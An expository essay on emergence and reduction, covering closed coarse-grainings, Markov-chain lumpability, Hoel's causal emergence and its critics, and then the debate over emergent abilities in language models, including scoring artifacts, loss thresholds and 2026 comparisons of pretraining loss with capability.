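A suitable G exists exactly when any two states with the same coarse description still share a coarse description one step later, so a single counterexample rules it out. Suppose someone tracks only the number of live cells in the Game of Life. A row of three live cells becomes a column of three, but three live cells in an L shape become a two-by-two square, which has four. The count is a static property that can be read off the grid, but no rule can predict the next count from the present count alone.

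Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give an example that passes the test. In the one-dimensional automaton called rule 150, a cell becomes live when an odd number of the three cells centred on it are live. If live cells count as 1 and dead cells as 0, and the ends of the row are joined to form a ring, each old value enters three of the new ones, so the new total is odd exactly when the old total was odd. Anyone who knows whether the number of live cells is odd or even at one step therefore knows it for every later step.

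A description can pass the test without being informative. Under rule 60, a cell is live at the next step if either it or its left neighbour, but not both, is live now. Each cell's value affects two new values, so the number of live cells is even from the first step on, whatever the starting row. A coarse-graining that maps every state to a single higher-level state also passes, for any rule.

### Merging the states of a Markov chain

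A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Grouping its states produces another Markov chain, whatever the starting probabilities, if any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group. Mathematicians call the original chain strongly lumpable with respect to that grouping.

Imagine weather with three states, drizzle, downpour and dry, and a forecaster who merges the first two into "wet". If a dry day follows drizzle and downpour with the same probability, say 0.3, the forecaster can work with "wet" and "dry" alone, however often drizzle turns into downpour. If the probability is 0.5 after drizzle and 0.1 after downpour, the chance that a dry day follows a wet one depends on the kind of rain, so the merged description is not closed, meaning it can't predict on its own.

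The Ehrenfest model of a gas shows how much a lumpable description can leave out. Molecules are divided between two connected chambers, and at each step a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. With 40 molecules, there are about 1.1 trillion ways to assign them to the chambers, but only 41 possible numbers of molecules on the left. Suppose the chosen molecule always moves and 30 molecules are on the left. The number on the left falls to 29 with probability 3/4 and rises to 31 with probability 1/4, no matter which 30 molecules are there. The count can therefore be simulated exactly without simulating individual molecules.

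Most ways of merging states fail the condition. A merged description can also look like a Markov chain and still not be closed, as in a four-state example from Rosas and colleagues. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. The system moves into A from state 1 or 3 and into B from state 2 or 4, with either member of the group equally likely. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. Past letters therefore don't help predict the next one, even though the current state determines it.

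### Carroll and Parola's classification

Carroll and Parola define ordinary emergence by the commuting condition, which they allow to hold only approximately and only in certain circumstances. The glider's rule, "one cell right and one cell down every four steps", holds only in certain circumstances because it fails once the glider runs into something. They then classify cases by how the higher level relates to the parts at the lower level.

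| Type | Distinguishing feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The lower level has no division into parts. | Classical mechanics emerges from quantum mechanics. |
| 1a, direct | Each higher-level part consists of particular lower-level parts, and a short formula gives its state. | The Earth's centre of mass follows an orbit. |
| 1b, incompressible | As in 1a, but the definition is little shorter than a list of cases. | A glider crosses the grid. |
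| 2, nonlocal | The higher level does not respect which lower-level parts are near each other. | A treaty affects relations between countries. |
| 3, augmented | The higher level has variables that the lower-level state does not fix. | Consciousness, according to some theories. |

Type 0 covers quantum mechanics because a single wave function describes all the particles together and generally does not split into a separate one for each particle. When it nearly does, and each particle's wave function stays concentrated in a small region, the particles' average positions and momenta approximately obey Newton's laws.

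The distinction between 1a and 1b is meant to replace talk of surprise with an objective measure, the length of the shortest program that carries out the coarse-graining. Carroll and Parola accept that this is a matter of degree. The glider is a mild case because the list of its patterns is already short, though it can't be shortened much. It contains sixteen five-cell patterns, four for each of four directions of travel.

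Types 0, 1 and 2 are all weak emergence, because the lower level determines everything at the higher level. Type 2 even includes lower-level rules with a term that takes effect only in special arrangements of very many parts. An example is the longer rule for single cells that could reproduce an apparent power of gliders.

Only type 3 is strong emergence. In this type, one lower-level state can correspond to several higher-level states, so supervenience fails. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to expect this for fundamental particles and many reasons to doubt it. But their scheme clarifies what a strong emergentist would need to specify: the extra variables and the conditions under which they begin to affect the parts.

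### More efficient prediction

Carroll and Parola leave open how to measure the worth of a higher-level description. The statistician Cosma Shalizi had proposed a way in 2001, in an online notebook called *Emergent Properties*. He proposed that higher-level variables emerge if they are a function of the lower-level ones and people can predict them more efficiently than the lower-level ones. Rosas and colleagues describe efficiency as the information that the past gives about the future, divided by the information a forecaster must track to make the best possible forecast.

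For example, suppose a system has two independent parts, a lamp and a switch. The lamp alternates between on and off. At each step, the switch keeps its position with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1. Each part takes one bit to track.

| Description | Information about the future | Information to track | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and switch | 1.53 bits | 2 bits | 0.77 |
| Lamp only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
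| Switch only | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 |

Both parts are closed, since neither affects the other, but only the lamp emerges by Shalizi's criterion. Tracking the lamp alone gives a forecaster more prediction per bit than tracking both parts, while tracking the switch alone gives less. So the criterion excludes some closed descriptions that nobody would want. Shalizi also proved that, for an ideal gas of single atoms, thermodynamics emerges from statistical mechanics in this sense.

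Shalizi is a reductionist and sees no conflict between the two positions. He thinks reductionists ask only for supervenience, though Weinberg also wanted the higher-level laws to follow from the lower-level ones.

### Software and hardware

Rosas and colleagues use computer software as their model of a closed level. When a program sets c to a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the electrons in the transistors. They ask when a natural system has such a level, and distinguish three kinds of closure.

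A higher level is informationally closed if knowing the complete lower-level history would not improve predictions of the higher level's future based on its own history. Causal closure is defined by grouping histories that lead to the same probabilities for the higher-level future, first among lower-level histories and then among higher-level ones. The level is causally closed if the two groupings match group for group, so that any lower-level difference that changes those probabilities also shows up in the higher-level history. Rosas and colleagues prove that these two kinds of closure always occur together.

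Computational closure concerns the simplest machine that could generate each level's behaviour. It holds when merging states of the lower level's machine produces the higher level's machine. If each higher-level state depends on only one lower-level state at a time, informational closure implies computational closure. Computational closure does not imply informational closure, as the chain that looked like coin tosses shows. The simplest machine for a series of fair coin tosses has a single state, and merging all the states of any machine produces it. The chain is therefore computationally closed, but it is not informationally closed because the lower level still predicts every toss.

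Because these definitions refer to histories, they admit some descriptions that fail the one-step test. Suppose a system repeats the cycle a, b, c, d, and an observer merges a with b into A and c with d into B. The observer sees AABBAABB and so on. Either A or B can follow a single A, so the merged states do not form a Markov chain. But two letters in a row determine the next one, and once the observer has seen them, knowing the lower-level state would not improve the prediction. Remembering the previous letter serves the same purpose as including velocity in the state of a moving body.

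Their most suggestive example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which many units switch on and off and the connections between them store a few patterns. Each unit's input depends on the network's current state only through how similar that state is to each stored pattern. In a network with 1,000 units and five patterns, the five current similarities are enough to calculate the probabilities of the five similarities at the next step. Memory recall therefore has a closed description that doesn't refer to individual units.

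Closure can also be nested. For example, suppose a walker moves at random over a network of five tight communities, two with ten nodes and three with twenty. All links within communities have one strength, and all links between them have another. The sequence of nodes the walker visits is a Markov chain, and so are the sequence of communities and the sequence of community sizes, which has only two values.

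Rosas and colleagues say that a causally closed process can fairly be described as causing its own future. They prove that lower-level differences hidden from the higher level do not affect its future. If their description implies that the lower level is no longer a sufficient cause, contrary to the premise of Kim's exclusion argument, it goes further than their proof. They add that the result supports conclusions about interventions only if the lower-level description includes everything relevant. Otherwise, it is a result about prediction. McKenzie, who defines emergence as novelty, finds it unclear how any of the three closures relates to that definition.

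### Closed and still derivable

A closed level can be used independently of the level below it, because someone who knows the higher-level rule G and the present higher-level state needs nothing else to predict the next one. But closure also lets us derive G from the lower-level rule F. We can take any lower-level state that belongs to a given higher-level state, apply F, and coarse-grain the result. Closure guarantees that every such lower-level state leads to the same higher-level state, so this procedure gives G for every case.

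In Nagel's terms, the coarse-graining P is the bridge law and G is the law to be derived. The argument about rule 150 is a small reduction of this kind. It derives a conclusion about every possible row from the rule for single cells and the definition of "odd". Weinberg's claim about the weather needed a similarly general derivation, which a simulation of one cold front could not provide. A proof that a description of fronts was closed under the physics of air and water would also derive the law of fronts.

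People often learn a higher-level law first, by observation, and may use it for centuries without knowing F. Different lower levels, such as an abacus and a laptop, can also yield the same G, each through its own derivation. Rosas and colleagues point out that the lower level still determines which higher-level processes can run on it, so their view does not imply that any material can run any process.

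A higher-level description that isn't closed can also reduce to lower-level rules. In the Game of Life, the number of live cells at one step doesn't determine the number at the next, but anyone can find the number at any later step by running the rules and counting. A closed description doesn't guarantee a shortcut, either. A Turing machine built from gliders has a closed description in terms of its tape and internal state, but we may still have to run that description to learn what the machine will do.

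### Effective information on four states

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the bolder claim that a higher-level description can do better than the lower-level one it comes from. He and two colleagues introduced this idea in 2013 and called it causal emergence. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel 2016) explains it with a measure called effective information. To measure it, an experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often and records the next state. Effective information is how much the next state reveals, on average, about which state the experimenter chose.

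The smallest version of one family of Hoel's examples has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 move uniformly among themselves, and state 4 stays put:

```
from      to 1    to 2    to 3    to 4
  1       1/3     1/3     1/3      0
  2       1/3     1/3     1/3      0
  3       1/3     1/3     1/3      0
  4        0       0       0       1
```

1. If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
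2. Once the choice is known, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for states 1 to 3 and zero for state 4. The average is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits.
3. The effective information is the difference, about 0.81 bits.

Merging states 1 to 3 gives a single state, M, which always leads to M, while 4 still always leads to 4. If an experimenter chooses each of these two states half the time, they can always tell from the outcome which one they chose, so the effective information is 1 bit, about 0.19 bits more than before the merge. The gain is larger in Hoel's own example, which has seven states in the first group instead of three. As the group grows, the lower level's effective information falls towards zero while the merged description's stays at 1 bit.

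### Where the gain comes from

Besides merging states, the two calculations weight them differently. Choosing each of the four states a quarter of the time means choosing the group M three quarters of the time. Choosing M and 4 equally often gives the four states weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. With those weights, the uncertainty about the next state is about 1.79 bits, of which about 0.79 remain once the chosen state is known, so the lower level also carries 1 bit.

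| Weights on states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four states | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Each row compares the two levels under the same experiment, and neither row shows a gain. The reported gain comes from comparing the 0.81 in the upper row with the 1 in the lower row. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that merging states never increases the information when both levels use the same weights. Any gain in effective information from a coarse-graining therefore comes from a change of weights.

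In a 2016 paper, Hoel interprets the change by treating a higher-level description as a code for a communication channel. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry under the best choice of weights for its inputs, and engineers design codes to approach it. The analogy is sound, but the four-state chain's capacity of 1 bit is a property of the four-state table itself, and an experimenter who works with all four states can reach it by choosing state 4 more often.

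Several critics have objected to the choice of weights or to what Hoel concludes from it. Aaronson, in a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, took Hoel to be claiming that scientific reductionism is false. Hoel (2021), in *A primer on causal emergence*, replied that Aaronson's criticisms seemed to rest on a misunderstanding of the theory. Dewhurst (2021), in *Causal emergence from effective information*, questions whether the result is either causal or emergent, and argues that the measure supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what is informative to an investigator. The table above favours Dewhurst's reading, since the chain is the same in every row and only what the experimenter decides to do changes.

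Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that Hoel's higher-level variables make interventions ambiguous. In the weather example, if a dry day follows drizzle with probability 0.5 and a downpour with probability 0.1, "make it wet" has no definite effect until someone specifies the kind of rain. Hoel's method uses the average, 0.3, which matches neither. They also object that leaving some variables out of a causal model and then merging states can give a different result from merging first. They attribute both problems to the averaging and the equal weights. Interventions on the four-state chain are not ambiguous, because the chain is lumpable and so all three ways of bringing about M have the same effect.

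Hoel defends weighting the states at each level equally on the grounds that scientists already do so. Someone testing a light switch compares "up" with "down" without weighting each position by how many atomic arrangements realise it. This is a good reason to use equal weights when the question is about the switch, but it does not show that an account of the atoms would leave anything out. The same person could set the atoms to an "up" arrangement in half of the trials.

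### The revised theory

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts that a theory of causal emergence should not depend on the assumptions behind effective information. The new version starts from two features of causes, sufficiency and necessity. For example, a thermostat reads 20°C because of the room's temperature. That temperature is necessary for the reading, but the exact arrangement of the air molecules is not, since countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

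The revised score is high when each state has few possible successors and different states have different successors. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the old information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. In the four-state chain with equal weights, the lower level scores 0.81/2, or about 0.41, and the merged description scores 1. With matched weights, the lower level scores 0.5 and the merged description still scores 1. Matching the weights removed the gain before but no longer does, so Hoel can fairly say that the gain no longer depends on equal weights.

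The higher level's gain survives under matched weights because both levels carry 1 bit, but the lower level's bit is divided by 2 and the higher level's by 1. Hoel's example in support of the revised score shows the same effect. It has eight states in two groups of four, and each state is equally likely to move to any state in its own group. Equal weights on the eight states already imply equal weights on the two groups, so effective information is 1 bit at both levels, but the revised score rises from 1/3 at the lower level to 1 at the higher. The score measures how fully a description uses the distinctions it draws. This is an objective fact that helps in choosing a description, but it is not evidence that the higher level has any additional influence.

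*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the score to every possible way of merging states. A system with eight states has 4,140. The paper credits each description with how much it improves on the best of the finer descriptions beneath it, and most get no credit. In a five-state system with one starting state, a two-state cycle and two end states, only five of the 52 descriptions contribute. The largest contribution comes from dividing the states into start, cycle and end, as a person probably would. Jansma and Hoel write that earlier mathematical criticisms of the score do not apply to the new version.

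Unlike Hoel's earlier work, their analysis does not require a description to preserve the lower-level dynamics. They report that checking for this made no significant difference to their results, but they do not give the data. Without this requirement, a description could score well and still mispredict, which matters for reduction. A description can also be closed without improving the score. For example, if a system has eight states and never changes from one to another, merging them into two groups gives a closed description but no gain, because the lower level already scores 1. Hoel uses this point to argue against treating closure as a measure of causal emergence.

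No higher-level description can improve on a lower level in which each state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. The Newtonian mechanics of an isolated system is deterministic and reversible in this way. Hoel replies that most causal models in science are far from meeting these conditions, and that a model of the whole universe leaves nobody outside it to intervene. This reasonably defends the measure's usefulness to biologists, but it also means that the measure has no bearing on Weinberg's claim about fundamental laws if those laws are deterministic and reversible.

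Hoel grants that the higher levels in these examples are fully reducible, but holds that their gains are not. In one sense this is true by definition, since a gain is the amount by which the higher level's score exceeds the lower level's. But anyone can calculate both scores using only the four-state table and the decision to merge three of its rows.

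## Emergent abilities across AI models of different scale

AI researchers call an ability emergent in at least three senses. A trained network may have the ability when none of its parts do, large networks may have it when small ones don't, or a single network may gain it during training. Abbott wrote about complex systems in general, not these networks, so anyone applying static and dynamic emergence to them must first specify an underlying model.

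### One network, several networks or one training run

A language network contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, gives the longer text back to the network, and repeats. Generating an answer is therefore a run in which the state is the text so far and the rule is the network, whose weights stay fixed throughout.

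With this choice of underlying model, the ability to add two numbers is dynamic because it concerns what text follows the question, while the number of weights is static. An ability is also a disposition, since a network can add even when nobody is using it.

The second sense compares separate networks. No rule turns a network with 13 billion weights into one with 175 billion, and engineers usually train each from scratch. The points on a graph of ability against size are therefore not stages of one run, though the graph can look like a history. An ability that appears with size is neither static nor dynamic in Abbott's sense. Its appearance is more like the difference between a block of 100 coupled spins and a block of 1,000.

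Training is also a run of a system, in which the weights are the state and the training procedure is the rule that changes them. Whether an ability appears suddenly during training, as in the delayed learning called grokking, is a separate question from whether it appears suddenly as models get larger.

### The 2022 definition and its thresholds

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made the second sense standard in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They traced the idea to Anderson's "More Is Different" and compared the change to a phase transition. On their graphs, the score stays close to chance until the models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance.

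They measured scale by the number of weights and by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Most of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question. These are some of the thresholds they collected:

| Task | Network | Weights | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
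| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On the last task, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded at a larger scale without the major changes they had proposed.

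Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Training on written instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion weights or fewer on new tasks, and improved it only in much larger models.

Wei and colleagues did not regard these thresholds as fixed. On 14 tasks, a PaLM network with 62 billion weights scored above chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. They suggested that better training data and a different way of encoding digits might explain the difference. Other researchers soon showed that instruction training could produce the same benefit in a network with 11 billion weights. So the size at which an ability appears in one family of networks is not necessarily the minimum size needed for that ability.

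### How an all-or-nothing score produces a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Exact match, a common method, gives full marks to an answer identical to the correct one and none to an answer with a single wrong digit. If the correct answer has ten tokens, and a network gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

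| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as accuracy per token rises, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even though the network doesn't change abruptly at any point. A short test exaggerates the effect. A network with a true score of 0.001 has about a 90 per cent chance of getting no answers right in a test of 100 questions, which would make it look completely unable to do the task.

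The same reasoning applies to three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* gives accuracies of 1 per cent for a network with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. Accuracy rises by about 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between the first two networks and 64 between the last two, so improvement seems to speed up. But if every answer had four digits and the network got each one right or wrong independently, the accuracy per digit would be 32, 53 and 95 per cent. That is a rise of 64 points per tenfold increase at first and 37 later, so the apparent acceleration would disappear. This is only a rough check, because some answers have three digits and a mistake in carrying can affect several digits at once.

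Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many tokens of an answer needed correcting, performance on arithmetic improved smoothly with size. With larger tests, even the small networks scored above chance. They found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. They also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing harsh scores. This shows that a score can create a jump by itself, but not that every reported jump arises this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case as being that accuracy jumps while the probabilities of individual tokens follow a smooth power law.

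Wei and colleagues had conceded part of this a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small networks assigned more and more probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that this did not explain why the scores later rose sharply or let anyone predict at what scale they would.

The word "mirage" fits the inference that something inside the network must have changed abruptly, but it is misleading about usefulness. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so someone who needs ten correct digits in a row benefits from the improvement between the second and fourth rows of the table.

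### Thresholds that a gentler score does not remove

Multiple-choice scoring can also make a gradual improvement look like a jump. It records only which option the network ranks first, so a slight rise in the probability of the correct option can turn a zero into a one. This matters because many emergent tasks are multiple choice, and, as Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2022, small mistakes in long answers cannot explain the jumps on those tasks. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from the truth, the jumps they examined in another family of networks, LaMDA, disappeared.

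The design of the networks provides a stronger reply to the mirage claim. A language network processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve at a given level of difficulty without a minimum number of layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim, and for that task it is, because a different scoring method cannot make up for missing layers.

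The limit applies to a fixed number of passes through the layers, but a network makes another pass for every token it writes. Writing out intermediate steps therefore lets it spread a long calculation over many tokens. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues cite, this began to help with eight-digit addition in networks with only 40 million weights, after extra training. So the network size a task requires depends partly on how many tokens the tester lets the network write.

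Zhengxiao Du and colleagues made the most direct case for thresholds in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared networks by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss measures how badly a network predicts ordinary text. Networks of different sizes that had reached the same loss got about the same scores. On some tests, including MMLU and school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then the scores rose, whatever the size of the network. The pattern persisted when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures such as the Brier score.

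This result is more robust than a steep curve because it concerns a flat stretch, whereas how steep a curve looks depends on the units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, where each extra unit always represents the same amount of change. The evaluation group METR, for example, rates AI systems by how long their tasks take people. Using 228 tasks and 26 systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same improvement can therefore look like a leap when plotted by task length but a small step when plotted by difficulty.

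If the probabilities behind a score do not change, no score computed from them will change. But the probabilities can change while an exact-match score stays flat, because exact match is a coarse-graining that gives very different sets of probabilities the same mark. A flat line in exact match is therefore weak evidence that nothing is improving, while a flat line in the probabilities is strong evidence. A flat line in Du and colleagues' continuous measures is much closer to strong evidence, although a finer measurement, such as the network's probabilities for the steps of a solution, might reveal progress that those measures miss.

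The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability that jumps on a pass-or-fail score but grows smoothly on a finer one should count as emergent. It should under Abbott's definition, which requires neither suddenness nor surprise. Under the 2022 definition, the answer depends on how accurate a network must be before the ability counts as "present".

### Deriving an ability from the loss

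Wei and colleagues inferred that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller networks. This is true if "extrapolating" means extending the line of scores. In the ten-token example, small networks score near zero, so extending their line doesn't show the later rise. But the score is p to the tenth power, so someone who knows how p grows with size can calculate where the score will rise. An ability can therefore be absent from small networks, present in large ones, and predictable, much as Butterfield holds that behaviour can be both emergent and deducible.

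Forecasters usually start from pretraining loss. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. If it gave probability qᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its loss over n tokens is

L = −(1/n)(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ)

Perplexity, which equals e^L, is another way of stating the same quantity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, and researchers have fitted one such trend over more than seven orders of magnitude.

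To predict how well a network adds from a law about its loss, a forecaster needs a further law that links loss to addition, as Nagel needed a bridge law to get from molecular energy to temperature. In one case, the link follows from the definitions. If the correct answer has k tokens and the network's average loss on those tokens is ℓ, then the probability that it writes exactly that answer is e^(−kℓ). For example, it gets a ten-token answer with a loss of 0.05 per token right 61 per cent of the time. The formula holds even if the tokens are not independent, as long as the network picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities and only one answer counts as correct.

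However, scaling laws describe L, the loss on text in general, and L does not determine ℓ, the loss on the answers. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on arithmetic, and a network's loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to 0.1. The network goes from guessing digits to getting nearly all of them right, but its overall loss falls by only 0.022. Another network's loss could fall by the same amount because it got slightly better at spelling names. Overall loss is a coarse-graining that averages over everything a network predicts, so networks with different abilities can have the same loss.

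Multiple-choice tests also make scores harder to predict from loss, as Schaeffer and other colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a small network gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong option 0.25, while a larger one gives them 0.35 and 0.40. The loss on the correct option falls from 1.20 to 1.05, but the larger network picks the wrong answer. To predict the score, a forecaster must also predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

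A reliable link is still possible despite these gaps, but it has to be tested by experiment. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had successfully predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, based on networks trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. In a broader test, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The linking laws therefore seem to hold only for some tasks and some ways of training.

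Yudkowsky made the strongest version of this complaint when OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The GPT-4 forecast is at most a partial exception, because it used compute to predict one programming score and did not cover the network's other abilities. A smooth loss curve doesn't answer his complaint either, because he is objecting to the lack of a law linking loss to capabilities.

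### Networks with the same loss and different abilities

The 2026 figures also provide a direct test of whether loss determines ability. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on the pace of development. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a network will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

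oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists these values for OpenAI's networks, with an index of general capability in the last column:

| Network | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by more than 15 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

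Capability therefore does not supervene on pretraining loss. That lower-level description is incomplete, like Abbott's row of bits without bit 3, because it omits everything that happens to the weights after pretraining. This is not evidence that two networks with identical weights could differ in ability when given the same questions and the same procedure for picking tokens. Du and colleagues found that networks with equal loss get equal scores, which is also compatible with the table, because they compared networks that they had trained in similar ways and without reinforcement learning.

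The length of the run matters as well. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a research note of 5 December in which METR suggests that networks differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a network predicts someone else's text, one token at a time. Solving a hard problem may take thousands of tokens of the network's own text, and the network has to detect and correct its mistakes along the way. If METR's hypothesis is right, a forecaster has to predict a dynamic property of long runs from a measurement of single steps, and small differences in those steps may not be what matters most.

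### Compute, algorithms and the break in the loss curve

In 2022 it was reasonable to plot abilities against training compute because the networks being compared were fairly similar in design, but methods have since changed too much for this. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress (better ways of training with the same resources) has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his figure that most Claude networks released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That is less than 40 times as many as were used to train PaLM, which passed the test of word meanings in 2022, a much smaller task than the software projects that current networks complete.

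*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient, ranging from about a threefold to a fourfold gain per year. At the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 81 in four years. If this applied equally to every task, the threshold for three-digit addition would have dropped from 2.3 × 10²² operations to about 2.8 × 10²⁰ in that time. The gains may differ between tasks, but a compute threshold should be stated with a date and a training method, much as Nagel said that a claim of reducibility needs a date.

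Loss is a better axis in this respect, since it reflects improvements in pretraining methods as well as compute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 networks, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss followed a power law in compute, we would expect the decline to slow, because each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

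This break is not an emergent ability in the 2022 sense, because the graph's horizontal axis is release date and the later networks differ from the earlier ones in more than scale. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI's test sample is small. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Each company uses its own data, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the values. The Anthropic curve makes a pure artifact less likely, but it does not show which of the other explanations is correct.

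The loss and the scores have also changed at different times. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering. Then the loss began to fall faster, but according to METR's December note, two broad capability indices show no break at that time. A law linking loss to capability scores would have to include at least the amount and kind of reinforcement learning and the length of the runs. The published figures cover too few networks to fit such a law with confidence.

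### A compressed description inside the network

Some researchers think scores are the wrong place to look for emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence*, by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, applies its requirement of a compressed, predictive description to the inside of the network, which must form a few higher-level variables and use them to produce its answers. A jump in accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Fluid dynamics describes large numbers of molecules by a few quantities such as pressure, and this requires no abrupt change. A program may fail completely until a programmer adds the last missing loop, but its sudden success does not make its behaviour emergent.

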